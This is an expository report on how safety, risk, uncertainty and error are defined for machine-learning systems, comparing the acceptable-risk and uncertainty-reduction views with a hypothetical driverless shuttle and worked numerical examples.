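# Safety, Risk, Uncertainty and Error in Machine Learning Systems

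## Safety, risk and machine learning: the basic terms

In machine learning, a program derives its behaviour from examples instead of following rules that somebody wrote out. When developers make part of a larger system this way, that part is called a learned component. *On the Safety of Machine Learning* (Varshney and Alemzadeh, 2016) lists uses of such components in surgical robots, self-driving cars and the electricity grid, and in decisions about parole, medical treatment and loans. Mistakes in these settings can hurt people, so builders, regulators and the public want to know whether the systems are safe. However, *Concept Creep in Safe Artificial Intelligence* (Fearnley and Habli, 2025) reports no clear consensus, among practitioners or academics, about what makes an artificial intelligence (AI) system safe.

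Some of that disagreement is about values and some is about evidence, but a fair amount comes from vocabulary. Safety engineers, decision theorists and machine-learning researchers mean different things by "risk".

### Harm, hazard and failure

This section illustrates the terms with a hypothetical driverless shuttle that runs on a fixed route through a town. A learned detector reports from camera images whether a person is in the path. The shuttle stops if the detector reports a person and keeps going otherwise.

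Harm is a loss serious enough to count as a matter of safety, such as a broken leg but not a passenger's late arrival. Varshney and Alemzadeh count an unwanted outcome as harm only when its severity exceeds some threshold. Definitions of harm also depend on the kind of loss. Safety science, as Fearnley and Habli describe it, has traditionally counted damage to human health, property and the environment, with most attention to direct physical injury. They argue that people who write about AI have stretched the word to cover systemic injustice, threats to human existence and milder effects on mental wellbeing. Which losses are included can determine whether a system is judged safe, before anyone has measured anything. For example, an unfairly refused loan is hard to place on the traditional list, yet Varshney and Alemzadeh treat many bad outcomes of automated decisions about people as safety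 issues.

A hazard is a state or condition of a system that can lead to harm. ISO 12100, an international standard for machinery, separates three stages, which *Pre-Execution Safety Gate & Task Safety Contracts for LLM-Controlled Robot Systems* (2026) illustrates with a hot surface: the surface is the hazard, a person within reach of it creates a hazardous situation, and the burn is the harm. The safety engineer Nancy Leveson defines a hazard slightly differently, as a system state that will lead to a loss when it meets worst-case conditions in the environment. *From Silos to Systems* (2024) applies her definition to AI. The moving shuttle is itself a hazard under the ISO definition, but under Leveson's a better candidate is the shuttle travelling closer to a pedestrian than its stopping distance, which designers can try to prevent.

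A failure is an event in which a system's service departs from what was required of it. Failures and harms can occur without each other. If the shuttle's battery dies in the depot, the shuttle has failed and nobody is hurt. If its designers required it to recognise only people who are standing, it can meet that requirement and still run over someone who has fallen. Such cases help explain why safety engineers start from hazards and, as *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems* (2026) notes, do not typically define safety as the prevention of failures.

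### Five meanings of "risk"

In everyday speech "risk" refers loosely to the possibility that something bad will happen. The philosopher Hansson (2004), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk*, distinguished five technical meanings and illustrated all of them with smoking:

1. An unwanted event that may or may not occur. Lung cancer is one of the major risks for smokers.
2. The cause of such an event. Smoking is a health risk.
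3. The probability of such an event. The risk that smoking will shorten a smoker's life is as high as 50%.
4. The statistical expectation of such events, which is their probability multiplied by a measure of their severity. The total risk from smoking exceeds that from any other cause that risk analysts have studied.
5. The fact that someone decides with known probabilities. Researchers know the probabilities of smoking-related diseases so well that the choice whether to smoke can count as a "decision under risk".

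Professional risk analysts mostly use "risk" to mean expected severity. Mathematicians have calculated expectations since the 17th century, but Hansson's entry *Risk* in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy (2007) traces this use of the word to a 1975 study of nuclear reactor safety known as WASH-1400. If severity is measured in deaths, an accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 1,000 that would kill 50 people carries a risk of 0.05 deaths a year, and so does an accident with a yearly probability of 1 in 20 that would kill one person. Some analysts regard this as the only correct use of the word, but Hansson doubts that it captures everything essential about risk.

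Safety standards tend to define risk more loosely. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026) gives the usual definition in safety engineering, a "combination" of the probability of harm and its severity, which could mean multiplying the two or placing them on a grid of categories. In this report, unqualified "risk" means expected harm, the severity of each possible harm weighted by its probability.

### Known and unknown probabilities

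Decision theorists distinguish between risk and uncertainty, a distinction that the expectation tends to hide. Someone decides under risk when they know the possible outcomes and the probability of each, and under uncertainty when they don't know the probabilities or know them only roughly. *Safe Design* (Hansson, 2006) contrasts a bet at the roulette table with a choice between two dinner parties. The gambler can work out the probability of every result, but the guest can't, and may not even be able to list what could happen, since uncertainty also covers unknown outcomes.

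Probabilities are rarely fully known outside casinos and textbooks. Hansson concludes that people make almost all real decisions under uncertainty, and that treating a decision as one under risk is a deliberate simplification. This simplification is often harmless. Engineers with long, well-documented experience of a valve can treat its failure rate as known. They have much less evidence about a new type of component, or about the same valve in a setting where nobody has tried it. People also react to new designs in ways that failure rates don't describe. For example, drivers with better brakes have been found to drive faster or brake later.

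There is a serious objection to drawing the line at all. On the Bayesian account of rationality, a reasoner should assign a definite probability to every statement about the world, and unknown probabilities then disappear. Hansson replies that no human mind could keep up such a web of probabilities, and that people cope by treating most of their beliefs as provisionally certain. Varshney and Alemzadeh acknowledge the Bayesian position and keep the distinction anyway. For safety, the practical point seems to survive whichever side is right. A Bayesian can put a number on the chance that the invented shuttle's detector will misbehave in its first snowfall, but if the shuttle has never met snow, that number has no record of frequencies behind it. (Machine-learning researchers also sort the uncertainty inside a model into kinds, according to whether more knowledge could remove it.)

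### Absolute and relative, objective and subjective safety

"Safe", like "risk", has more than one meaning. Absolute safety is certainty that no harm will occur, while relative safety means that harm is unlikely but possible. Hansson writes in *Safety Engineering* that engineers can achieve only relative safety, and that regulations and standards set different levels of it, most of them high. He blames the ambiguity for many misunderstandings between experts and the public. For example, the shuttle's operator may call it safe and mean one serious injury in ten years, while a parent at the bus stop takes the word to mean no injuries at all.

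Gottschalk-Mazouz (2019), in *Philosophical Perspectives on Safety and Risk*, points out that each sense of "risk" can be read objectively, meaning that something bad can happen, or subjectively, meaning that someone thinks it can. In the Stanford entry's example, a person who does not know whether grass snakes are poisonous is uncertain about the one in front of her, but she runs no risk of poisoning, because the species is not poisonous. Similarly, a system is objectively safe if harm is unlikely, and subjectively safe for a person who believes that harm is unlikely.

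Möller (2005) argues in *Analysing Safety* that the objective safety engineers would like to certify is, strictly speaking, out of reach, because every evaluation of risk is an estimate based on incomplete knowledge. He proposes an intersubjective concept of safety, based on knowledge that people can share, as the nearest available alternative. Even if the limit is only on what anyone can know, and the shuttle has some true rate of injury, a regulator who has to license it has only estimates to work with.

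### How a component learns from examples

Most of the learned components that matter here come from supervised learning. Developers collect many examples, each pairing an input with a label, the correct answer for that input. For the shuttle, the input x is a camera image, and the label y is 1 if a person is in the path and 0 if the path is clear. The component is a function, h, that takes an image and returns a prediction, h(x). The function contains numbers, often a great many, that are adjusted during training.

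To adjust a model in the right direction, developers need a score for each prediction, which a loss function L computes by comparing the prediction with the label. The zero-one loss is 0 for a correct prediction and 1 for a wrong one. The squared loss is the square of the difference between the prediction and the label. For an image with a person in it, labeled 1, a detector that returns 0.9 has a squared loss of 0.01, and one that returns 0.2 has a squared loss of 0.64.

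What developers would like to make small is the expected loss, the average penalty over all the cases that the detector might meet, with each case weighted by its probability:

R(h) = E[L(h(X), Y)]

The capital letters X and Y stand for an image and label drawn at random from the true distribution of cases, and E stands for the average over that distribution. Since nobody knows the distribution, developers estimate the expected loss from the m training examples that they have:

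R_emp(h) = (1/m) × [L(h(x₁), y₁) + … + L(h(xₘ), yₘ)]

This is the empirical loss. Duarte, Seljak and Terao (2025), in *Machine Learning*, describe the whole procedure for a component that tells electrons from protons by the energy they leave in a particle detector. A computer changes the component's internal numbers in small steps, each of which lowers the average squared loss on the training examples. The zero-one loss changes in jumps, so it has no slope for the procedure to follow, though it would be the more obvious choice. The developers then measure the loss again on separate test examples, because a component can fit its training examples closely and do worse on new ones. Finally, they choose a threshold, a value of the output above which the component reports a proton or, in the shuttle's case, a person. A lower threshold means fewer misses and more false alarms.

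The estimate is less reliable the more the examples differ from the cases the system meets in use. If developers photographed the route in summer and the shuttle runs in winter, they have measured the loss over the wrong distribution.

### Why expected loss is not risk

Machine-learning texts, including the one by Duarte and colleagues, call R(h) the "risk" and R_emp(h) the "empirical risk". Like the engineer's risk, R(h) is an average weighted by probability, but it averages a different quantity. Varshney and Alemzadeh observe that a loss function usually measures an abstract distance between a prediction and a label, without accounting for injury or death. Under the squared loss, a detector that returns 0.2 for a person receives the same penalty as one that returns 0.8 for an empty road.

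Some figures for the invented shuttle illustrate the gap. It makes one million stop-or-go decisions a year, and a person is in the path in 100 of them. The detector misses 1% of these people and raises a false alarm 0.5% of the time when the path is clear. A serious injury follows 10% of misses; in the rest, the person may step aside, for example. The figures exclude injuries from needless stops, though a hard stop can throw a standing passenger. The table compares this detector with a useless one that always reports a clear path.

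| Expected in one year | The invented detector | A rival that always reports "clear" |
|---|---|---|
| Misses | 1 | 100 |
| False alarms | about 5,000 | 0 |
| Average zero-one loss per decision | about 0.005 | 0.0001 |
| Serious injuries | 0.1 | 10 |

The rival is fifty times better by zero-one loss but a hundred times worse by expected harm. A competent developer would notice so obvious a problem and could correct it by making the loss penalize a miss far more than a false alarm. Varshney and Alemzadeh allow for this, and add that the penalty may also have to depend on the input, since the same miss matters more when a vehicle is moving fast. They worry that physical systems such as vehicles can produce so many different outcomes that developers could hardly list them all, let alone assign a penalty to each.

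A low average can hide rare but severe losses. In *Credal Machine Learning for Risk-Averse Decision Making*, Löhr, Muschalik and colleagues (2026) call a model unsafe if its mean error is low but its worst losses are very large, and they train models to reduce the average loss over the worst cases instead. The same criticism applies outside machine learning, because expected harm is also a mean. One injury every ten years and a crash that injures ten people once a century both average 0.1 injuries a year.

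### Three views of safety

On the acceptable-risk view, a system is safe when it poses no unacceptable risk of harm. Fearnley and Habli describe this view as dominant, especially in industry. Hansson and Möller developed the view, for engineering, that safety requires reducing uncertainty about harm as well as the risk of it, and Varshney and Alemzadeh carried this view over to machine learning. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) applies a systems view, which builds on Leveson's work, to the most advanced AI. On this view, safety is a property of the whole arrangement of machines, people and oversight, and a component on its own is neither safe nor unsafe.

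All three camps could accept the figure of 0.1 serious injuries a year and still disagree about whether the hypothetical shuttle is safe. They would want to know who may declare that figure acceptable and how far to trust the 1% miss rate behind it. They would also have to settle whether anyone can measure the detector's uncertainty, what counts as a detector error, and how many needless stops are worth accepting to avoid one miss. Finally, they would have to decide whether a second sensor or a human attendant can make up for the detector's mistakes, and how much a test record or a mathematical proof can establish about a road the shuttle has not yet driven.

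## The view that a safe system is one with acceptable risk

On the acceptable-risk view, the hypothetical shuttle is safe if and only if 0.1 serious injuries a year (100 people in its path × 1% missed × 10% of misses causing a serious injury) is an acceptable risk. Other facts about the shuttle matter only if they change the risk or how much risk is acceptable.

### Definitions in standards and law

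Most official definitions of safety take this form. The first edition of Guide 51, which the International Organization for Standardization (ISO) and the International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publish for people who write standards, defined safety as "freedom from unacceptable risk of harm". IEC 61508, the general standard for safety-related electronics and software, shortens this to "freedom from unacceptable risk". For systems that store electrical energy, IEC defines safety as "freedom from risk that is not tolerable" and notes that people should define intolerable risk case by case. In aviation, a slide by Transportstyrelsen, the Swedish transport agency, quotes the International Civil Aviation Organization's definition of safety as a state in which risks are "reduced and controlled to an acceptable level".

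Definitions of risk vary more. The entry *Risk* in the IEC's online vocabulary, taken from the 1999 edition of Guide 51, gives the usual engineering definition, a "combination" of the probability and severity of harm. The European Union's AI Act defines risk in almost the same words and requires that the remaining risk from high-risk systems be "judged to be acceptable". ISO 31000, a standard for managing risk in any organisation, defines risk much more broadly as the effect of uncertainty on objectives, which Aven, Ben-Haim and colleagues discuss in the *Society for Risk Analysis Glossary* (2018). By that definition, the shuttle's timetable is at risk in the same sense as the pedestrians, so anyone defining "safe" still has to decide which objectives are matters of safety.

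The most specific document on AI in cars is ISO's *Road vehicles — Safety and artificial intelligence* (ISO/PAS 8800, 2024). It deals mainly with machine learning and describes properties of AI systems that a manufacturer can use to argue for the "absence of unreasonable risk", where the risk is of undesired behaviour by the whole vehicle. ISO listed the document for revision in February 2026.

Safety standards define safety more consistently than people who work in safety do. In *What is safety?*, Raheemy, Sherratt and Hallowell (2025) asked the title question of 518 people, mostly in North American construction, utilities, and oil and gas, and found no shared definition. "Risk" was still the most prominent word in the answers, just ahead of "hazard". The respondents had volunteered, so they may not be typical.

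### The case for the view

The best argument for this view is that no system can be absolutely safe. The National Academies' *Machine Learning for Safety-Critical Applications* (2025) reports that commercial jets had a fatality risk of 0.11 per million flights in 2022. At that rate, a person who flew every day could expect to go about 25,000 years before a fatal accident. A definition of safety that required zero risk would still class those jets as unsafe, so it would be of little use to anyone choosing how to travel.

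Risk also comes in degrees, so safety can be measured on the same scale. *Definitions and Terminology*, an engineering chapter, calls safety the contrary of risk and gives the example of German roads, where a person's chance of dying is roughly 1 in 15,000 a year. The corresponding safety is 14,999 in 15,000. (The chapter credits the mathematician Abraham de Moivre with defining risk as expected loss in 1711, long before the idea was used in reactor safety.) A common scale lets designers compare very different improvements. Halving the shuttle's miss rate would reduce the expected injuries from 0.1 to 0.05 a year, and so would driving slowly enough that only 5% of misses cause a serious injury. The designers can then choose the cheaper change or the one they trust more.

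DNV's *Safety is our Top Priority?* contrasts safety as a state that an activity either has or lacks, as when a pilot completes a checklist, with safety as a quantity that varies. Regulators need a yes-or-no answer, which a quantity alone doesn't provide. The acceptable-risk view combines the two conceptions by setting a limit on the quantity. It also lets people consider cost. The philosopher Wolff points out that once people admit that a safety measure could be too expensive to be worth adopting, they need some way to decide which measures are worthwhile.

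### Three ways to set the limit

A regulator can set a limit on acceptable risk in advance. *The Concept of “Acceptable Risk” Applied to Road Safety Risk Level* reports that such limits exist in medicine, aviation, rail and workplaces, apparently for people passively exposed to a risk. Road users have traditionally counted as active participants who accept the current risk. The article argues that they are mostly passive victims too, and that the limits used elsewhere would require road risk to be 100 to 1,000 times lower than it is today.

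Suppose the shuttle's town sets a ceiling of 0.05 serious injuries a year. The shuttle fails, but it would have passed with a ceiling of 0.2. The town also has to decide whose risk to count. If one commuter accounts for 50 of the year's 100 encounters, she bears half the total risk and has a 1 in 20 chance of serious injury every year. A limit on the total risk could permit that, while a separate limit on the risk to any one person could rule it out.

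A ceiling on risk gives an operator no reason to improve once the system is below it. This may be partly why Aven's *Risk analysis and management* lists the idea that acceptance criteria contribute to a high safety standard as one of the field's "myths". British practice also requires risk to be "as low as reasonably practicable" (ALARP). The operator has to keep reducing the risk until the cost of the next reduction is grossly out of proportion to its benefit.

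For example, suppose that a second camera would cost £20,000 a year and, by halving the shuttle's misses, prevent 0.05 injuries a year. That is £400,000 per injury prevented. If the town values preventing a serious injury at £200,000, an ordinary cost-benefit analysis rejects the camera, but ALARP might still require it. If the town regards a cost as grossly disproportionate only when it exceeds three times the benefit, the operator must spend up to £600,000 per injury prevented. These figures are invented, and the valuation is the hardest to defend in practice. Wolff asks whether the value of preventing a death should be the same for different people, or for different sizes and types of risk. Aven considers it another myth that cost-benefit analysis can verify ALARP.

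The third option is to compare the machine with the human it replaces. If human drivers on the same route seriously injured 0.3 people a year, the shuttle would prevent two out of three of these injuries. I expect many towns would find this the most natural test, because refusing the shuttle means keeping the drivers.

The comparison also depends on which human drivers are chosen. The average includes people who drive drunk or tired, and a professional bus driver on a familiar route would be a harder standard to meet. If road risk is as far above other ceilings as the road-safety article claims, even a good driver may be a lenient benchmark. Comparing total injuries can also hide a change in who gets hurt. Compared with the old drivers, a detector that misses wheelchair users more often than other people could injure fewer people overall and still put wheelchair users in more danger. With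 these invented limits, the same shuttle fails the ceiling, fails ALARP until it has a second camera, and passes the comparison with human drivers. This leaves aside how hard both injury rates are to measure.

### Equal risks with different worst cases

One injury every ten years and one ten-injury crash every century carry the same expected harm, but a town might reasonably fear the crash more because it could overwhelm the local hospital. Aven and colleagues note in their glossary that expected consequences can be informative for large populations and for individual risk, "but not otherwise". An operator with 1,000 such shuttles could expect about 100 injuries a year and would probably see close to that number if the injuries were independent, but a town with one shuttle will see no injuries in most years.

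Defenders can reply that the fault lies in how the town measured severity. If ten injuries at once are worse than ten separate injuries, the severity scale should reflect that. Suppose that the town scores each accident by the square of the number of people injured:

- One injury every ten years: 0.1 × 1² = 0.1
- Ten injuries at once every hundred years: 0.01 × 10² = 1

The crash now counts as ten times the risk. The arithmetic works, but squaring is only one of many possible choices, and the town can't use accident data to decide which to make.

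*Definitions and Terminology* offers two other replies. First, an expected value doesn't have to assume a bell curve, on which extreme events are very rare, so an analyst can include a list of extreme events and assess the likelihood of each separately. Second, analysts don't have to convert every harm into money. They can report deaths, injuries, property damage and lost ecosystems separately. Both replies seem to me to answer the charge that the view ignores these things, though they weaken one of its main attractions.

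 If one design injures fewer people and another destroys less property, the separate entries don't show which design is safer.

Some people would skip the weighing and apply the precautionary principle. As Oxford University Press' *Risk and uncertainty* describes it, nobody has to determine the probability of a nuclear meltdown to justify precautions against it. It is enough that a sufficiently bad outcome may occur without them. Applying the principle means taking worst cases seriously, but it does little to help the town choose between two shuttles, because almost any vehicle could kill someone.

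### Acceptable but not safe

A different objection is that whether a risk is acceptable depends partly on what people gain by taking it, and safety doesn't seem to depend on that. The mountaineers who tried to climb Everest before 1953 accepted the risk, and at least thirteen people died on their expeditions. Many people who escaped from slavery in the American South risked severe punishment or death. The risk was worth taking, given what they were escaping, but it would be strange to call the escape safe.

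The shuttle has the same problem. If the operator halves the fares, the benefits increase, and the town may accept a risk of 0.1 injuries a year that it previously rejected. The shuttle would then count as safe under this view, although its detector, its brakes and the danger to pedestrians had not changed. The pedestrians may also not be the people who benefit from the lower fares.

Safety can instead be defined by the probability of losing something of value, without considering benefits. This definition separates two meanings of "safe" that are often conflated. A thing is safe as a cause if it is unlikely to bring about a loss, and safe as a recipient if it is unlikely to suffer one. A heavily armoured shuttle and its passengers could be safe as recipients, while the shuttle is dangerous as a cause to everyone outside. Under this definition, a benefit such as a lower fare no longer makes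 the shuttle safer. Some subjectivity remains, because people can disagree about probabilities and about what counts as a loss.

Defenders of acceptable risk can answer that society sets the limit, not a single climber or operator. The National Academies define tolerable risk as the level that is socially acceptable in a given context, and say that setting it requires a dialogue among engineers, companies, regulators and the public. This answers the case of the mountaineers, whose willingness to take a risk doesn't make it socially acceptable. It doesn't fully answer the case of the fares, because benefits can also sway a whole society. The Academies give the example of an aircraft whose tolerable risk differs between commercial and military use. The same aircraft, with the same risk, could therefore be safe in one use and unsafe in the other.

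A better reply is that "safe" works like "strong enough". A rope can be strong enough for a parcel and too weak for a climber, but this doesn't make its strength subjective. On this reading, the objection affects only the limit on acceptable risk. A cheaper fare may change whether the shuttle is safe enough for the town, but it can't make the shuttle safer, because its risk is still 0.1. Regulators can avoid most of the confusion by stating the risk separately from the reasons for accepting it.

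Whether people accept a risk depends on more than its benefits. Wolff proposes considering a hazard's cause as well as its probability and severity, because causes affect fear, blame and shame. An injury caused by skipped maintenance may be harder to accept than an equally likely and equally severe injury caused by a brake failure that nobody could have foreseen.

### Aven's reply: a different definition of risk

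Möller and Hansson also objected that a low estimate of risk doesn't make a system safe if the estimate rests on poor knowledge. The Norwegian risk researcher Terje Aven replied in 2009 that this depends on what "risk" means. If it means expected harm, a low-risk system can still be unsafe. If it means uncertainty about the consequences of an activity, together with their severity, then poor knowledge is already part of the risk, and "safe" can mean "of acceptable risk". The later glossary, whose expert group Aven led, includes this second definition of risk among several others and defines "safe" as "without unacceptable risk".

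An analyst who follows the glossary describes risk by specifying the consequences, a measure of the uncertainty about them (typically a probability), and the background knowledge behind both, with a judgement of how strong that knowledge is. Suppose two versions of the invented shuttle are each estimated to cause 0.1 serious injuries a year. One estimate comes from years of records on similar routes, and the other from a few hundred staged trials in a dry car park. Their expected harm is the same, but a regulator who follows Aven can accept the first shuttle and reject the second as too risky.

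*On how to conceptualise and describe risk* (Aven, 2011) separates the concept of risk from risk as a modelled quantity and from descriptions of risk. This makes 0.1 one part of a description of the shuttle's risk and leaves room for doubts about the number. *An uncertainty‐based risk perspective on risk perception and communication*, also by Aven, still treats uncertainty, rather than probability, as a main component of risk.

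The reply restores the definition but gives up some of the convenience that made it attractive. An estimate of 0.05 based on weak knowledge may be better or worse than an estimate of 0.1 based on strong knowledge, and the glossary has no formula for ranking them, so someone has to judge. Much of the remaining disagreement with Möller and Hansson looks verbal, since both sides want the regulator to examine the evidence behind the estimate. They differ over whether weak evidence is a kind of risk or a separate obstacle to safety, which also affects how each side explains why engineers use safety factors and lifeboats.

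### What the view implies for learned components

If safety is acceptable risk, a learned component needs no special standard. Designers judge it as they would a brake or a door, by how much it contributes to the expected harm from the whole system. According to the National Academies, designers often allocate risk or performance expectations to subsystems and components, and set a target for reducing the risk from each.

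For the shuttle, take the ceiling of 0.05 serious injuries a year and suppose that the brakes and doors account for 0.01. That leaves 0.04 for people whom the detector misses. With 100 encounters a year and a serious injury after 10% of misses, the highest permissible miss rate is:

0.04 / (100 × 0.10) = 0.004, or 0.4%

The current detector misses 1% of people, which is too many. If the shuttle drove slowly enough that only 4% of misses caused a serious injury, the limit would rise to 1% and the same detector would pass. Whether the detector is accurate enough therefore depends on the shuttle's speed and the number of people on the route.

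Older standards didn't make this calculation easy to apply to machine learning. Jacobs (2018), in *Safety through Machine Learning Applications*, examined ISO 31000 and IEC 61508 and concluded that neither dealt with wrong predictions by learning algorithms. A detector can miss a person even when every part works as designed, so a search for broken parts won't find the problem. Later documents have extended the approach to such cases. ISO 21448, a standard for road vehicles, covers systems that operate as intended but meet situations beyond their capabilities, and ISO/PAS 8800 covers undesired vehicle behaviour that results from "output insufficiencies" in AI.

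The view also doesn't require anyone to understand how a learned component reaches its outputs. An operator who can't explain why the detector misses certain people may still call the shuttle safe, as long as the detector's miss rate on the road stays within 0.4%.

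## The view that safety also requires less uncertainty

On the acceptable-risk view, the operator of the invented shuttle has to know the detector's miss rate on the road before calling the shuttle safe. Until the shuttle has driven there for a long time, the operator has only an estimate, which may rest on little evidence. Möller, Hansson and Peterson argued in *Safety is More Than the Antonym of Risk* (2006) that a system is less safe when there is little evidence for its estimated risk, even if the estimate stays the same. Varshney and Alemzadeh took their definition of safety in machine learning from this analysis.

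### What makes one situation safer than another

The analysis considers four features that might affect safety: the severity of the possible harm, its probability, epistemic uncertainty (missing knowledge about the situation) and control. Möller (2012), in *The Concepts of Risk and Safety*, discusses the same features. He keeps severity and probability because a situation becomes less safe when either rises and all else stays equal. However, he doubts that safety depends only on their product. Multiplying them requires a number for the severity of every harm. A death is clearly worse than a broken leg, but nobody knows how many broken legs would be as bad as one death.

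Möller's case for epistemic uncertainty starts with a traveller about to cross an old wooden bridge in the jungle. Local villagers tell her that bridges of this type collapse less than once in 10,000 crossings. In another version, she travels with scientists who inspect the bridge and put the chance of collapse at 1 in 5,000. The scientists' estimate is higher, but Möller finds it reasonable to prefer their bridge on grounds of safety, because they know much more about it.

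This example is ambiguous, because the traveller may doubt the villagers and put the chance of collapse at 1 in 1,000, in which case she is avoiding the higher probability of collapse. Möller's comparison of two ways to produce energy is clearer, because both have the same estimated probability of a severe failure. One is old and well tested, while the other is new and has no comparable record. He thinks people can reasonably regard the new method as less safe.

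Control doesn't need to be a separate component of safety, because it affects safety by raising or lowering the probability of an accident, and listing it separately would count the same effect twice. More human control can lead to more accidents, even though a plane sounds safer if its pilots can switch off the autopilot. A nuclear plant that runs almost automatically is safer than one that depends on frequent decisions by poorly trained staff, and even excellent staff can't adjust a reactor as fast as an automatic system.

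A critic can apply this argument to epistemic uncertainty and say that missing knowledge, too, may matter only because it changes the probability a sensible person would assign. Much of the dispute depends on whether that is true.

### Safety factors and lifeboats

Hansson supports the analysis by pointing to engineering practice. If safety meant only low expected harm, designers would stop adding protection once the risk calculation no longer justified the cost. They often add more than that, and Hansson thinks they are right to do so.

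One way they do so is with a safety factor, usually the ratio of the greatest load a structure can bear to the greatest load designers expect. A bridge with a safety factor of 2 can carry twice its expected maximum load. Toxicologists apply the same idea to substances in food. According to the Stanford entry *Risk*, they traditionally set the highest permitted human dose at one hundredth of the highest dose, per kilogram of body weight, that had no observable effect on animals.

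Standard accounts of structural mechanics, as Hansson reports them, list five sources of failure that safety factors guard against:

1. Loads are higher than anyone foresaw.
2. The material is worse than anyone foresaw.
3. The theory of how the structure fails is imperfect.
4. The structure fails in a way that nobody knows about.
5. Someone makes a mistake, for example in the design.

Loads and materials vary, and engineers can often describe the variation with probabilities, but they have few data on the extremes. Suppose that the invented shuttle's stopping distance averages 10 metres, with a standard deviation of 2 metres. Engineers could fit their test stops with either of two standard curves, the gamma and the lognormal. The curves give similar probabilities that a stop will take more than 15 metres, 1.3% for the gamma and 1.6% for the lognormal. For more than 25 metres, the gamma gives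 about 1 in 43 million and the lognormal about 1 in 870,000, which is some fifty times as likely. A few hundred test stops would rarely show which curve is right, but a designer can allow 25 metres for stopping without knowing.

The other three sources are errors in a theory or in its application, and Hansson thinks probabilities fail altogether for these. It is hard to see how a calculation could accurately correct for the possibility that it is wrong.

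His best-known example starts with the *Titanic*, which had sixteen watertight compartments and could stay afloat with four of them flooded. People believed that it was unsinkable, and it carried lifeboats for only about half of those on board. Hansson then imagines a shipbuilder with a convincing plan for a truly unsinkable ship. According to a risk analysis, the probability of sinking is extremely low, and lifeboats would cost more than $1 billion per life expected to be saved. That money could save far more people elsewhere. Hansson says that a good engineer should install the lifeboats anyway, because the analysis may be wrong and the result would then be disastrous.

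Someone who equates safety with low expected harm can explain the lifeboats too. Analysts make mistakes, so the real chance of sinking is higher than the analysis suggests. To put invented numbers on this, suppose that the analysis gives a 1 in 10 million chance that the ship will sink during its working life. Suppose also that there is a 1 in 1,000 chance that the analysis is badly wrong, and that a ship with a bad analysis has a 1 in 100 chance of sinking. The overall probability is

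0.001 × 0.01 + 0.999 × 0.0000001 ≈ 0.00001

or about 100 times the original figure. The cost of the lifeboats falls to about $10 million per life saved, and they may be worth buying. However, if the chance of a bad analysis is only 1 in 100,000, the cost falls only to about $500 million. The decision then depends almost entirely on how often analyses of supposedly unsinkable ships are badly wrong, and nobody has good records of that.

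Engineers may also have other reasons for extra protection. Sweden plans to put its nuclear waste in a copper canister, surround the canister with clay and bury both in deep rock. Hansson says that the usual standards of risk analysis wouldn't require all these barriers. He explains them as protection in case the canister fails for some unknown reason, but admits that they may also help to answer public opposition.

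*Principles of engineering safety* (Möller and Hansson, 2008) lists 24 principles from the engineering literature and argues that distinguishing risk from uncertainty makes important aspects of them easier to understand. This seems right. Möller's thesis *Safety and decision-making* (2006) makes the stronger claim that nobody can fully account for such principles if safety means only reducing risk. The lifeboat calculation is a reason to doubt the stronger claim, because it justifies the boats by expected harm alone, although it relies on a guessed probability.

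The possibility of error also matters to people who hear only the experts' risk estimate. Hansson points out that experts have made mistakes before, and that a rational person doesn't have to treat them as infallible. For someone who can't check the calculation, the chance that it is wrong may be most of the danger. *Safety and decision-making* argues similarly against the claim that the public is irrational to reject risks that experts recommend accepting. The public may still be wrong in a particular case, since experts can also overestimate a risk.

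### The definition applied to machine learning

*Engineering Safety in Machine Learning* (Varshney, 2016) defined safety as reducing or minimising both the risk and the epistemic uncertainty of harmful events. Under this definition, developers should try to make known harms less likely and also reduce the uncertainty that leaves unexpected harms possible. If the worst possible outcome is too mild to count as harm, they can ignore the uncertainty and focus on reducing the average loss. The definition doesn't set acceptable levels of risk or uncertainty, so a regulator who adopts it still has to decide how much of each to allow.

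Ordinary training is good at reducing average loss. As developers add examples, the average loss on those examples approaches the expected loss, if the examples come from the same distribution as the cases the system handles in use. Varshney, and later Varshney and Alemzadeh, gave four reasons why this isn't enough for safety.

The training examples may be unrepresentative because they come from the wrong distribution. Developers can sometimes correct for this, but only if they know how the distributions differ. For example, they can give more weight to winter images if they photographed the shuttle's route mostly in summer.

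Even a representative sample contains few examples of rare situations. If the shuttle's developers have no images of a person crawling, the detector's output for such a person depends on the training method's inductive bias, the assumptions it uses to fill gaps between examples. Those assumptions may work, but the examples give no evidence either way.

Averages are reliable only over many cases, and a system may face only a few that matter. If the invented shuttle had a true miss rate of exactly 1% and encountered 100 people in its path each year, it would miss nobody in about 37% of years and at least three people in about 8%. Varshney says that if a medical model will serve only a handful of patients, its maximum error matters more than its average.

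The usual loss function doesn't measure harm. It ignores injuries, and it may reflect one party's interests. In Varshney's example of a loan model, it suits the lender, who wants to approve only people likely to repay. Applicants want to be approved whether or not they are likely to repay, and society may want protected groups to be treated fairly.

The argument for adding uncertainty to the definition of safety rests mainly on unrepresentative samples and thin coverage, because both involve missing knowledge. Even if developers knew the miss rate exactly, chance could still produce more misses than expected over a small number of decisions, but an ordinary risk analysis can include that possibility. Developers can also make the loss function reflect injuries without mentioning uncertainty.

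Varshney also divides applications into two types. Type A includes medical diagnosis, loan approval and prison sentencing, where predictions can change people's lives, data are often unrepresentative and each system makes few predictions. Type B includes choosing the compression level of a video or the top story on a news site. Mistakes there do little harm, and developers can train on billions of examples and measure the average loss over millions of clicks. He concludes that average loss is a good enough guide for Type B.

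The shuttle fits neither type well. It makes a million decisions a year, which sounds like Type B, but a person is in its path in only 100 of them. Scale is also a doubtful sign of safety. *AI-related Risk and Uncertainty* (Zanotti, Chiffi and Schiaffonati, 2024) breaks risk down into the source of harm, the people exposed to it and their vulnerability. It gives recommender systems on very large platforms as the most prominent example of AI that may be high-risk because it reaches so many people. A large audience gives developers better data about average errors, but it also lets an unexpected harm affect more people.

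### Fog on the shuttle's route

Earlier figures for the invented shuttle assumed that its detector misses 1% of people in all conditions. Suppose instead that the 1% was measured only in clear weather. About 2% of the shuttle's operation is in fog, where nobody has tested the detector. The engineers can say only that the miss rate in fog is between 1%, if fog makes no difference, and 60%.

If people step into the shuttle's path as often in fog as at other times, then

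overall miss rate = 0.98 × 1% + 0.02 × miss rate in fog

The table keeps the other assumptions: 100 people in the path each year, and a serious injury after 10% of misses.

| Miss rate in fog | Overall miss rate | Serious injuries a year |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.0% | 0.10 |
| 5% | 1.08% | 0.108 |
| 30% | 1.58% | 0.158 |
| 60% | 2.18% | 0.218 |

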